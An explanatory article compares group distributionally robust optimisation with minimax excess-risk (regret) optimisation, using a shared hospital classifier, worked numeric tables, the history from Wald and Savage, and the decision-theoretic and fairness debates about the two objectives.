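# Excess-risk versus raw-risk objectives in distributionally robust optimisation

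## Groups, risk and worst-case training

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for choosing a decision or predictive model that performs as well as possible on whichever probability distribution in a given set is worst for it. Ordinary training, by contrast, assumes that the model will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, trace the field to work by Scarf in 1958. Much of the literature uses a neighbourhood as the set, which contains every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution. Group DRO uses a finite set, with one distribution for each group that the model has to serve.

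The group on which a model performs worst can be defined by either of two measures. The usual measure is the model's expected loss on each group. The alternative subtracts the lowest expected loss that any available model could reach on that group, leaving only the part of the loss that a better model could remove. The choice of measure can change which model is selected from the same data.

### One classifier for several hospitals

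Suppose m hospitals want to share a classifier that predicts from a patient's record whether the patient has a certain disease. The hospitals serve populations with different demographics, so each has its own distribution of patients, P_1 to P_m. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this case as its motivating example.

Write w for a model, that is, one setting of the classifier's adjustable parameters. The model class W is the set of all settings that training may choose from, for instance all linear scores on twenty test results, or all neural networks of one architecture. A loss function ℓ(w; z) gives a number for how badly the model predicts on a single patient z. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, though training normally uses a smoother substitute. The risk of w at hospital i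 is its expected loss on a random patient of that hospital:

R_i(w) = E[ℓ(w; z)], with z drawn from P_i.

With the simple zero-or-one loss, R_i(w) is just the share of hospital i's patients whom the model misdiagnoses.

Nobody knows the distributions P_i exactly. What the hospitals have is records, and the standard recipe, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the pooled records. With plenty of data this comes close to minimising

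Σ p_i R_i(w),

where p_i is the share of the records that came from hospital i. The trouble with an average is easy to see. If a large hospital supplies 90% of the records and the model errs on 5% of its patients, while a small one supplies the other 10% and the model errs on 40% of them, the average error is 8.5%, which looks respectable. The shares may also change after training. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, group patients by the combination of medical tests they received, and they point out that the training shares only reflect how often doctors happened to order each combination while the data were being collected.

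Group DRO drops the shares and minimises the largest risk:

min over w in W of max over i of R_i(w).

In the example above, the goal would now be to lower the small hospital's 40%, and the large hospital's 5% would not affect the objective until the two figures were equal.

### From a maximum to a set of weights

A maximum over a list is awkward to optimise directly. As w changes, the identity of the worst hospital can switch, and the objective has a kink wherever it does. The usual remedy is to rewrite the maximum over hospitals as a maximum over group weights q = (q_1, …, q_m), which are non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such weightings is the simplex, written Δ_m. For any model w,

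max over i of R_i(w) = max over q in Δ_m of Σ q_i R_i(w).

A weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers it averages, so the right-hand side is at most the left. Putting all the weight on the worst hospital, which is a corner of the simplex, gives the largest risk, so the right-hand side is also at least the left, and the two are equal. With risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35, equal weights give about 0.22, while the weights (0, 0, 1) give the maximum, 0.35.

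The reformulation helps because Σ q_i R_i(w) is linear in q and, if every R_i is convex, also convex in w. Training can then be treated as a convex-concave saddle-point problem, a two-player game in which one player chooses w to minimise the sum and an adversary chooses q to maximise it. There are well-developed methods for such problems. At the best w, several hospitals usually tie for worst, and the adversary spreads the weight over them rather than putting it all on one.

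Konti and colleagues also interpret each weighting q as a possible mix of patients at deployment, so Σ q_i R_i(w) is the model's risk on that mix. A model with a low worst-group risk therefore has a low risk on every mix of patients from the same hospitals.

### Minimal risk and excess risk

Even a hospital that could have the whole model class to itself would usually be left with some errors. Its minimal risk is what the best model for that hospital alone achieves:

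R_i* = min over w in W of R_i(w).

The excess risk of w at hospital i is R_i(w) − R_i*, where R_i* is the lowest risk that any model in the class can achieve there. It is never negative, and when it is zero, no other model in the class would do better at that hospital, whether its patients are easy or hard to diagnose. But a raw risk of 0.2 could be the best achievable result at one hospital and a poor result at another.

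It is tempting to read R_i* as the noise in hospital i's data, and the literature encourages this. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe the subtraction as taking out each distribution's "intrinsic difficulty". But R_i* is a property of the data and the model class together. The quantity that depends on the data alone is the Bayes risk, B_i, the lowest risk that any predictor whatever could reach from the recorded features. The full risk splits into three parts:

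R_i(w) = B_i + (R_i* − B_i) + (R_i(w) − R_i*).

The middle term, R_i* − B_i, is the extra risk that comes from restricting the model to the class. Suppose the disease is common among patients with very low or very high values of some blood marker, and rare in between. A linear score on that marker cannot express the pattern, so R_i* stays well above B_i even if the marker fully determines the diagnosis. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) allows for this case, since its class need not contain the Bayes-optimal predictor. If the hospitals enlarge the class, R_i* can fall, which raises the excess risk of an old model even though its predictions have not changed.

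The Bayes risk also depends on what the hospital records. Konti and colleagues consider two groups from the same population, one of which has all the tests recorded for the other and some extra ones. They prove that if the model class for the group with more tests includes models that ignore the extra ones, that group's minimal risk is no higher than the other's. This is because any model that works without the extra tests works equally well when they are recorded. So two hospitals with identical patients can have different values of R_i* because only one of them owns a scanner. Below, "noise" means chance in the outcome, unmeasured features, and patterns that the model class cannot express.

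### What the subtraction changes

Minimax excess risk optimisation (MERO) puts excess risk where group DRO has raw risk:

min over w in W of max over i of [R_i(w) − R_i*].

The same rewriting expresses the worst-group excess as a maximum over q of Σ q_i [R_i(w) − R_i*]. Its smallest value over w is p*, which is zero only if a single model is the best in the class for every hospital.

For ERM the subtraction would be pointless. With fixed shares p_i,

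Σ p_i [R_i(w) − R_i*] = Σ p_i R_i(w) − Σ p_i R_i*,

and the last sum does not contain w. Every model's score drops by the same amount, so the ranking of models stays as it was. This is probably why the distinction between risk and excess risk gets so little attention in ordinary training, where minimising one minimises the other.

Once the weights depend on the model, the last sum is no longer constant. Hospital i counts as worse off than hospital j under raw risk when R_i(w) − R_j(w) is greater than zero, and under excess risk when that difference is greater than R_i* − R_j*. If hospital i has the higher minimal risk, the two objectives disagree about which hospital is worse off for any model whose difference lies between zero and R_i* − R_j*. If all the minimal risks are equal, there are no such models, and group DRO and MERO have the same solutions.

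Subtracting R_i* affects the model only through the weights. For a given q, the gradient with respect to w is Σ q_i ∇R_i(w) in both problems, because R_i* does not depend on w. The problems differ in which hospitals the adversary gives more weight. In practice R_i* has to be estimated, and errors in the estimate harm the model by shifting weight to the wrong hospitals.

The weights also mean something slightly different in MERO. The weighted sum of excess risks is generally larger than the excess risk on the corresponding mix of patients, because Σ q_i R_i* uses each hospital's own best model, while the minimal risk on the mixed population must come from a single model. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), noticed this gap in an equivalent decision problem, and also that the two quantities have the same maximum over the weights. The excess risk on any mix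 is at most the weighted sum, which is at most the largest single excess, and all three are equal when all the weight is on the hospital with that excess. A bound on the worst hospital's excess risk therefore also bounds the excess risk on every mix.

### Where the idea and its names come from

Both objectives are much older than machine learning. In 1939, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the procedure with the smallest maximum risk, according to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), a history of the period. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives the mature version, in which risk is expected loss plus the expected cost of experimentation, and the maximum is taken over all the distributions that might be the true one. Wald also showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax procedure minimises average risk under a "least favorable" prior distribution. In group DRO,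 the adversary's weights at the solution are such a prior over the hospitals.

Leonard Savage introduced the subtraction in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Wald's book. As Giocoli recounts, Savage defined the loss of an act in a given state as the most that any act could earn there minus what this act earns. This is excess risk expressed in earnings instead of losses, with states corresponding to groups and acts to models. Savage reports in his 1954 book that Wald never wrote about this version and in conversation called it Savage's invention. Savage was inclined to give Wald some of the credit, because in the problems Wald treated as typical, every state has some act that is perfect in it. The minimal risks are then all zero, so the two rules coincide.

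That book's argument for subtracting uses the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another loses 1 unit of utility whatever its condition. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10, through injury, if it is not. A person who wants the worst outcome to be as mild as possible throws the ladder away, for a certain loss of 1. A free test beforehand cannot improve the worst case, because a defective ladder still means a loss of at least 1, so the rule recommends throwing the ladder away however well it does in the test. Savage thought this absurd. Throwing away a sound ladder falls 2 units short of the best act (the 1 lost and the 1 forgone), and a reliable test can remove nearly all of that shortfall. The raw worst case does not reflect this improvement because it is set by the unavoidable loss from a defective ladder, much as a hospital with a high R_i* can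 set the worst case regardless of improvements at the others.

The example is stronger evidence against raw minimax than for the excess-risk rule. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, notes that Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that the excess-risk rule shares the flaw of disregarding even extensive information.

Others had proposed the word "regret" for this shortfall. Savage disliked it because it seemed too emotional and suggested that the person eventually learns how large the shortfall was, but the word stuck. Perakis and Roels used a regret objective in 2008 for the newsvendor problem, the choice of how many papers to stock before demand is known. Also in 2008, Antos and colleagues made a related correction for unequal noise in reinforcement learning. Agarwal and Zhang brought the objective into the learning theory of distribution shift in 2022 as minimax regret optimisation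 (MRO). They preferred it to DRO mainly because of unequal noise across test distributions.

Operations researchers tend to use the name "distributionally robust regret optimisation", which Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, treat as another name for MRO. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) calls it the absolute regret formulation and credits Savage's 1951 article.

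Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) distinguish ex-ante from ex-post regret in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*. Ex-ante regret, which is excess risk, compares a decision with the best single decision for the whole distribution. Ex-post regret compares it with the best decision for each individual outcome, as though the hospital could pick a new model for every patient after learning the diagnosis. A rich model class will nearly always contain some model that gets a given patient right, so in classification the ex-post benchmark is close to zero. Ex-post regret is then close to raw risk, so only ex-ante regret corrects for hard groups.

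In online learning, "regret" instead means a learner's total loss over many rounds, with one decision per round, minus the total loss of the best fixed decision in hindsight. Excess risk evaluates one finished model on one distribution. Both senses can easily appear in the same discussion, since Agarwal and Zhang's training method relies on an online learner with low regret in the online-learning sense. Zhang and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by renaming the objective MERO.

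## How a noisy group dominates the raw-risk objective

The main argument for MERO is that group DRO gives too much weight to groups with a high minimal risk. Suppose the disease is especially hard to predict at hospital k, so R_k* is high. Every model in the class has a risk of at least R_k* there, so its worst-group risk is also at least R_k*. If the best model for hospital k has a risk no higher than R_k* at every other hospital, its worst-group risk is exactly R_k*, the lowest possible, so it solves the group DRO problem. The adversary can then put all the weight on hospital k, and the m hospitals end up with a model that hospital k could have trained by itself.

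This condition becomes easier to meet as R_k* grows, because the other hospitals' risks only have to be no higher than the noisy hospital's. Those risks may still be far above their own minimums.

### A constant and a fair coin

In their Proposition 1, Agarwal and Zhang use a small example to prove that the two objectives can select different models. The outcome is always 0.1 in group 1, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in group 2. Each model predicts the outcome with a single number w, and the loss is the squared error. The class contains only two models, w = 0.3 and w = 0.6.

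In group 1 the risk of w is (w − 0.1)². In group 2 it is the average of w² and (1 − w)², which equals (w − 0.5)² + 0.25. The 0.25 is the variance of the coin, and no choice of w can reduce it.

| Model | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Largest risk | Excess, group 1 | Excess, group 2 | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

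Group DRO selects 0.6, while MERO, which subtracts each group's minimal risk (0.04 for group 1 and 0.26 for group 2), selects 0.3. Compared with 0.3, choosing 0.6 lowers the risk in group 2 by 0.03 but raises it in group 1 by 0.21, seven times as much. The true means are 0.1 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2, so 0.3 is 0.2 away from each, while 0.6 is 0.5 away from group 1's mean and 0.1 away from group 2's.

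Under group DRO's objective, 0.6 is the correct choice because it has the lower worst-case loss. Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which raw risk arguably leads to the better choice.

The two objectives also disagree when there are more than two models to choose from. Let w be any number between 0 and 1, and let the outcome in group 2 keep its mean of 0.5 but have variance v. MERO now minimises the larger of (w − 0.1)² and (w − 0.5)², which does not depend on v, so the solution is always 0.3, with a largest excess risk of 0.04. Group DRO minimises the larger of (w − 0.1)² and (w − 0.5)² + v. For v up to 0.16, the solution makes the two risks equal, which gives w = 0.3 + 1.25v. For larger v, group 2 has the higher risk even at its own best guess, so the solution stays at 0.5. The weights follow from setting the weighted gradient to zero at the solution, q_1(w − 0.1) + q_2(w − 0.5)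 = 0.

| Variance v in group 2 | Group DRO solution | Weight on group 2 | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 0.16 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 (the coin) | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

So a moderately noisy group pulls the solution towards its own mean, but it gets all the weight only once its variance reaches 0.16. This threshold is the squared distance between the two means, which is also the risk in group 1 of using group 2's best guess.

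### Wrong labels in the training data

The same concentration of weight occurs in actual training. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) trained a linear classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. The same rule generated the true labels in all three groups, but the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in one of the large groups, in the training data only.

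With a fifth of the noisy group's labels flipped at random, no classifier can bring the expected cross-entropy (the usual training loss for classifiers) on that group below about 0.50, although it can come close to zero on the clean groups. The noisy group therefore had the highest loss throughout, and group DRO trained on that group alone. The resulting classifier had an average worst-group test loss of 0.35 over six runs, compared with 0.25 for the comparison method, which favours the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss over all groups. Group DRO's learned parameters also varied far more between runs, with a variance of 1.88 against 0.32. Piratla and colleagues found the same pattern with a deeper network on images of handwritten digits.

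In the coin example, the noisy group pulled the model towards a different answer. Here all three groups shared the same correct classifier, and the damage came from group DRO ignoring 550 clean examples and learning from 450 others, some of which had wrong labels. The experiment did not include MERO, so it is evidence of how group DRO fails but not of how well subtraction repairs the failure.

The noise was only in the training labels, which also matters. If a hospital's records contain coding errors, its high training risk exaggerates how badly the model serves its patients, so there is little reason to base the weights on it. But if the disease itself is unpredictable at that hospital, the patients really do face the high risk, and the case for subtracting it is more disputable.

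### Equal means and unequal variances

Agarwal and Zhang also compare what the two objectives guarantee when the groups agree on the right answer. Suppose the outcomes in every group are Gaussian with the same mean but different variances, Var_1 to Var_m, and the task is again to guess the outcome under squared loss. The shared mean is the best guess for every group, so p* is zero. For models trained on samples, the guarantees for every group i are

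R_i(w_MERO) ≤ Var_i + ε and R_i(w_DRO) ≤ max over j of Var_j + ε,

where ε is an allowance for sampling error. The raw-risk bound carries the largest variance over to every group. With two groups of variance 1 and 100, it would allow a risk of about 100 in the precise group, which corresponds to a guess almost 10 units away from the mean. The excess-risk bound allows a risk of about 1 there.

These are upper bounds, and the raw-risk one makes group DRO look worse than it is. If the distributions were known exactly, minimising either objective would give the shared mean, but the results differ when the mean has to be estimated. With n observations from each group and n reasonably large, minimising the largest average loss amounts to using the noisy group's sample mean, whose expected squared error is 100/n. Minimising the largest empirical excess gives the midpoint between the two sample means,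 which reduces the error to about 25/n. Using the precise group's sample mean alone would reduce it to 1/n. Subtracting each group's minimum loss removes the noise level from the comparison between groups, but the noisy observations still affect the estimate.

### Fewer tests, higher minimal risk

Unequal information also leads to unequal minimal risks, even when every label is correct. Recording extra tests for a group never raises its minimal risk (Proposition 1 of Konti and colleagues, described earlier).

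The proof assumes that the two groups come from the same population, so deleting the extra tests from one group's records would leave data distributed exactly like the other's. This is a strong assumption in a hospital, where doctors may order extra tests because a diagnosis is unclear. Outcomes could then be harder to predict for the heavily tested patients.

Konti and colleagues built synthetic data that satisfy the assumption. Patients belong to one of three equally common classes, and the groups differ only in which tests they record. Guessing each class with equal probability gives a cross-entropy of 1.10. The largest group has only very noisy tests, so even the best possible predictor improves on this only slightly, to 1.01. In the smallest group, which has all the tests, the best possible loss is 0.15. Group DRO still brought the largest group within 0.02 of its optimum while leaving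 the smallest group 0.51 above its own.

A hospital could reduce this kind of minimal risk by buying equipment, unlike the risk that comes from chance in the outcome. The subtraction treats both the same way because it depends only on what a different model could achieve with the data already recorded.

### Excess risk as a distance

Under squared loss, excess risk has a geometric meaning. Write w(x) for the prediction of model w at features x, and h_i(x) for the average outcome in group i among patients with those features. The function h_i is the best possible predictor for the group. The risk then splits into two terms:

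R_i(w) = E_i[(w(x) − h_i(x))²] + E_i[Var_i(y | x)].

The left-hand term is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the best predictor's. The right-hand term is the average variance of the outcome among patients with the same features, which does not depend on the model.

Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, begin their case against raw risk with this split. On a single distribution the variance is constant, so minimising the squared loss brings the model as close as possible to h_i, even though h_i is never observed. They regard this as the purpose of minimising the loss. With several groups, the variance differs between groups, so the group with the largest loss may not be the one where the model is furthest from h_i.

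If the class contains h_i for every group, the minimal risk R_i* equals the variance term and the excess risk equals the squared distance. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) points out that the MERO solution then does not depend on the noise variances and coincides with the group DRO solution for noiseless data. This is why v dropped out of the coin example once w could be any number between 0 and 1.

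*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a different problem, compressing data from several domains into a few dimensions. With unequal noise, the excess-risk solution stayed close to the one for noiseless data, while the raw objective's worst-case reconstruction error rose. The raw objective was meant to control that error.

When the class does not contain h_i, the excess risk is a difference between two squared distances to h_i, that of w and that of w_i*, the best model in the class for group i. A small difference does not by itself mean that w and w_i* make similar predictions. Agarwal and Zhang show that it does if the class is convex, meaning that for any two models in the class, every weighted average of their predictions is also in the class. In that case

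E_i[(w(x) − w_i*(x))²] ≤ R_i(w) − R_i*.

To prove this, they move a small fraction α of the way from w_i* towards w. Convexity keeps the resulting model in the class, so its risk cannot be below R_i*. Expanding the squares gives

0 ≤ α² E_i[(w − w_i*)²] + 2α E_i[(w_i* − y)(w − w_i*)].

Dividing by α and letting α go to zero shows that the last expectation cannot be negative. Setting α = 1 makes the right-hand side the excess risk of w, which is therefore the squared distance plus a non-negative term.

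The coin example shows that without convexity, a model's excess risk can be smaller than its squared distance from the best model in the class. In the two-element class, the best model for group 2 is 0.6. The model 0.3 has an excess risk of 0.03 on that group, but its squared distance from 0.6 is 0.09. If we make the class convex by adding every number between 0.3 and 0.6, the best model for group 2 becomes 0.5, and the excess risk and squared distance of 0.3 are both 0.04. Linear models with unrestricted coefficients form a convex class. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because averaging the predictions of two networks may require a larger one.

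*Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (Zhang, Huang and Imai, 2024) relies on the variance cancelling for a more basic reason. The paper uses studies from several sites to predict how much a patient would gain from a treatment. No patient is both treated and untreated, so individual gains are never observed, and their variance cannot be estimated from the data without further assumptions. Excess risk avoids this problem because the variance, which is part of the raw risk, cancels out.

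Their solution is a weighted average of the sites' own effect functions, provided that the function class is convex and contains them all. Only the sites furthest from the solution can have positive weight. If the functions differ in a single slope, the solution uses the midpoint between the largest and smallest slopes. Adding a site with an intermediate slope therefore doesn't change the solution, but adding one with an extreme slope can change it a lot. Using excess risk thus prevents a site with noisy outcomes from dominating, but a site with an unusual treatment effect still can. Zhang, Huang and Imai note that the variance argument is specific to squared loss, though they derive a related solution for a broader family of losses.

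The distance interpretation also extends the guarantee to some groups that were absent from training. Freni and colleagues consider a new group whose best predictor is a weighted average of the training groups' best predictors. If the features have the same distribution in every group and the class contains all such averages, the model's excess risk on the new group is at most its largest excess risk on any training group, however noisy the new outcomes are. Raw squared error has no such guarantee when noise levels differ, because the new group may be noisier than any training group.

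## How far the two solutions differ, and when raw risk is the better target

In the coin example, moving from the MERO solution to the group DRO solution lowers the worst-group risk by 0.03 and raises the worst-group excess risk by 0.18. The definitions alone bound both changes for any loss function, model class or number of groups.

### Two inequalities

Write w_MERO and w_DRO for the solutions of the two problems, and D for the worst-group risk of w_DRO, which is the lowest that any model in the class can achieve. The excess risk of w_MERO is at most p* in every group, so

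R_i(w_MERO) ≤ R_i* + p* ≤ max over j of R_j* + p*.

Since D is at least the highest minimal risk,

max over i of R_i(w_MERO) ≤ D + p*.

Choosing MERO therefore raises the worst-group risk by at most p*.

In the other direction, w_DRO has a risk of at most D in every group. D is at most the worst-group risk of w_MERO, which is at most the highest minimal risk plus p*. Subtracting R_i* gives, for every group i,

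R_i(w_DRO) − R_i* ≤ p* + (max over j of R_j* − min over j of R_j*).

The difference in brackets is the spread of the minimal risks. Choosing group DRO raises the worst-group excess by at most this spread.

The two models in the coin example have risks of (0.04, 0.29) and (0.25, 0.26). The minimal risks are 0.04 and 0.26, so the spread is 0.22, and p* is 0.03. The first inequality bounds the MERO solution's worst-group risk by 0.26 + 0.03 = 0.29, which equals its actual value. The second bounds the group DRO solution's worst-group excess risk by 0.03 + 0.22 = 0.25, and the actual value is 0.21.

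The spread also limits the increase in raw risk. No model has a worst-group excess below p*, so p* is at most the worst-group excess of w_DRO, which is at most D minus the lowest minimal risk. Substituting this into the first inequality shows that the worst-group risk of w_MERO is at most D plus the spread. If all the minimal risks are equal, both increases are zero and the two objectives coincide. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) notes that the corresponding rules in economics also agree when the best achievable welfare is the same in every state of the world.

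The two solutions differ most when the groups are aligned, meaning that one model reaches the minimal risk in all of them. Then p* is zero and w_MERO also solves the group DRO problem, but a group DRO solution need not solve MERO. Suppose the class contains only two models, with risks of (0.05, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.40). Both solve the group DRO problem because both have a worst-group risk of 0.40, yet the second has eight times the risk in group 1 and no lower risk in group 2. Its worst-group excess risk is 0.35, the full spread between the two groups' minimal risks.

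*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) warns of such ties and proposes breaking them by selecting, among the models with the lowest worst-group risk, those with the lowest second-highest group risk, and so on. This rule picks (0.05, 0.40) over (0.40, 0.40). It makes no difference in the coin example, because 0.26 is less than 0.29 and so there is no tie.

### Example 1: a large sacrifice for a tiny gain

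Agarwal and Zhang's own case against the excess-risk objective, their Example 1, has two groups and three models, with ε a small positive number.

| Model | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Largest risk | Excess, group 1 | Excess, group 2 | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| f_2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f_3 | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 + ε | 0 | 0.5 + ε |

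MERO selects f_2, whose largest excess risk is ε smaller than that of f_3. Group 2 then has a risk of 0.9 when it could have had 0.4, while group 1's risk is only ε lower. Group DRO selects f_3, which Agarwal and Zhang call "arguably the right choice".

Part of the trouble is that both objectives take a maximum. A maximum depends only on the largest value, so a tiny improvement in the worst group outweighs a large loss elsewhere. In the coin example, this led group DRO to give up 0.21 in one group for 0.03 in the other, and here it leads MERO to give up 0.5 for ε. In both examples, the model that seems preferable also has the lowest average risk over the two groups (provided ε is below 0.1), which is probably why the choice seems obvious.

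The rest of the problem comes from f_1, and it arises only because MERO subtracts each group's minimal risk. f_1 has a risk of 1 in group 2, so neither objective selects it. But it sets the minimal risk in group 1 to zero, which gives both f_2 and f_3 an excess risk of at least 0.5 there. Without f_1, the minimal risk in group 1 would be 0.5. The excess risks would then be (0, 0.5) for f_2 and (ε, 0) for f_3, and MERO would select f_3. Agarwal and Zhang think this problem can occur in practice when the best models for different groups differ greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

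### Dependence on models that are never chosen

The same effect can reverse a choice between two reasonable models. Suppose model a has risks of (0.10, 0.40) and model b has risks of (0.30, 0.30), and we then add a third model, c, with risks of (0.60, 0.05).

| Model | Risks | Excess without c | Largest | Excess with c | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10, 0.40 | 0, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0, 0.35 | 0.35 |
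| b | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.20, 0 | 0.20 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| c | 0.60, 0.05 | | | 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

MERO selects a when c is absent but b when c is added, although the risks of a and b do not change and c ranks last. Adding c lowers the minimal risk in group 2 from 0.30 to 0.05, which raises the excess risk of both a and b there by 0.25 and makes group 2 decisive. Group DRO selects b in both cases. In general, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out, worst-case rules that use raw payoffs keep the order of the existing options when others are added or removed.

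Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice among the others unless the new option is chosen. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to minimax regret in 1954 and considered it very serious.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) shows that the violation can go so far that any option that is strictly the cheapest in at least one scenario can be made the minimax-regret choice by adding one other option, whatever the rule selected before. The added option must be extremely cheap in that scenario and extremely expensive in the others. It raises every existing option's regret in that scenario by the same amount, enough to make that regret each option's largest. The existing option that is cheapest there then has the smallest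 maximum regret, since the added option is too expensive in the other scenarios. This effect is more limited in machine learning, because a non-negative loss keeps a group's minimal risk from falling below zero.

Anderson and Zachary worry about manipulation because planners use the rule to choose between firms' projects. Britain's National Grid, for example, applies it every year to proposals for reinforcing the electricity network. In one of their examples, the rule selects both X and Y when they are the only projects on offer, but only Y when a third project, Z, is also available, even though Z is never selected. Similarly, a hospital that wants more weight in MERO could lobby for the model class to include a specialist model that suits only its own patients. Adding c had this effect for group 2, whose risk fell from 0.40 to 0.30 while group 1's rose from 0.10 to 0.30.

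Anderson and Zachary also show that comparing models two at a time can even produce a cycle. Suppose three models have risks of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3, 0) in three groups, and the minimal risk in each group is the lower of the two risks being compared. The first model then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each time with a largest excess of 0.1 against 0.2. A team that tests every new model only against the one in use could keep replacing models without making progress. Taking minimal risks from one fixed class prevents this, because each model then has a single score.

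### Replies from decision theory

Manski answers that Chernoff reported an intuition without arguing for it. Manski judges the principle by whether violating it leads to worse outcomes, and notes that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. This is a fairly weak defence of MERO, since a unique group DRO solution is never dominated either. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that consistency axioms cannot settle such matters without the context of the decision.

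Another reply is that minimax regret satisfies a weaker principle, which may be all that one should ask for. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on Jörg Stoye's version, called independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. If, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as a new one, adding the new option does not change the choice among the existing ones. MERO satisfies this principle because adding a model that does not lower the minimum risk in any group leaves every R_i* unchanged. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that the weaker principle also rules out decoy effects, in which adding a plainly inferior option makes a similar one look attractive.

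So a new model can change the choice only if it achieves the lowest risk yet for some group, and that is arguably relevant. Before model c was added, the lowest known risk for group 2 was 0.30. Model c lowered it to 0.05, which made model a's risk of 0.40 for that group look much worse. The weakness of this reply is that c reaches 0.05 only by giving group 1 a risk of 0.60. Whether 0.05 should count as possible for group 2 depends on whether the group could use c by itself, as a hospital could if it were free to run its own model rather than having to share one with everybody else.

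Anderson and Zachary also prove that redesigning the rule does not solve the problem. Suppose there are at least three options and a rule minimises some continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets. If the rule also respects the independence of irrelevant alternatives, it amounts to minimising expected cost under fixed probabilities. For groups, this means fixed weights, so the subtraction does not change the solution, as in ERM.

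Another remedy is to replace the benchmark. Anderson and Zachary consider comparing each option with the median option in a scenario, which is much harder to manipulate by adding one extreme option. But a class such as all linear scores has no obvious median model. Freni and colleagues include the squared error of always predicting zero as a benchmark, which does not depend on the class. Subtracting it gives the "negative reward". The noise variance cancels, as it does in excess risk, and adding models cannot change the order of the others.

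However, this benchmark is also partly arbitrary, because the solution can depend on how the outcomes are recorded. In the coin example with w anywhere between 0 and 1, group DRO selects 0.5 and MERO selects 0.3. Minimising the largest negative reward selects 0.1, the group mean closest to zero. If the outcomes were recorded as one minus their present values, the means would be 0.9 and 0.5, and this rule would select 0.5. Converted back to the original scale, its answer would change from 0.1 to 0.5, while those of group DRO and MERO would stay the same.

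To compare the two rules on average, Anderson and Zachary drew the costs of three options in two equally likely scenarios at random between 0 and 1. The choice with the lowest worst-case cost had an expected cost of 0.343, and the minimax-regret choice had 0.329, about 4% less. The advantage is small and the setting very artificial, but the result counts against the idea that violating the principle must raise costs.

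### The fairness dispute

In decision theory, only one of the possible states is true, whereas groups such as hospitals all exist at once, and their patients bear the errors. Choosing between excess risk and raw risk therefore also means deciding what the groups are owed.

The literature on minimax group fairness mostly uses raw risk. It began as a reaction to the demand that a model's error be equal in all groups, which one can always meet by making the model worse for the groups it serves well. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, minimise the largest group loss instead. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, do the same but consider only Pareto-efficient classifiers, meaning no other classifier is at least as good for every group and better for one. They call this avoiding unnecessary harm, and prove that the result is at least as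 good for every group as any classifier with equal risks. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) traces the minimax idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that institutions should make the worst-off as well off as possible.

On this view, the absolute level of risk is what matters. A wrong diagnosis harms a patient just as much if every other model in the class would also have been wrong. A high minimal risk may well be the fault of whoever chose the model class. Suppose two hospitals both have a Bayes risk of 0.05, but a linear score suits only hospital B, so the minimal risk among linear scores is 0.25 at A and 0.05 at B. A model with risks of 0.26 at A and 0.10 at B has excess risks of 0.01 and 0.05. B is then worse off by MERO's measure, even though 0.20 of the risk at A comes from the decision to use linear scores.

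*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits each group's error into bias, variance and noise to separate the causes of such gaps. A difference in bias between groups indicates that the model class is not flexible enough to fit both. Reducing a difference in noise may require measuring additional variables. Excess risk omits the disadvantage a group has from either bias or noise.

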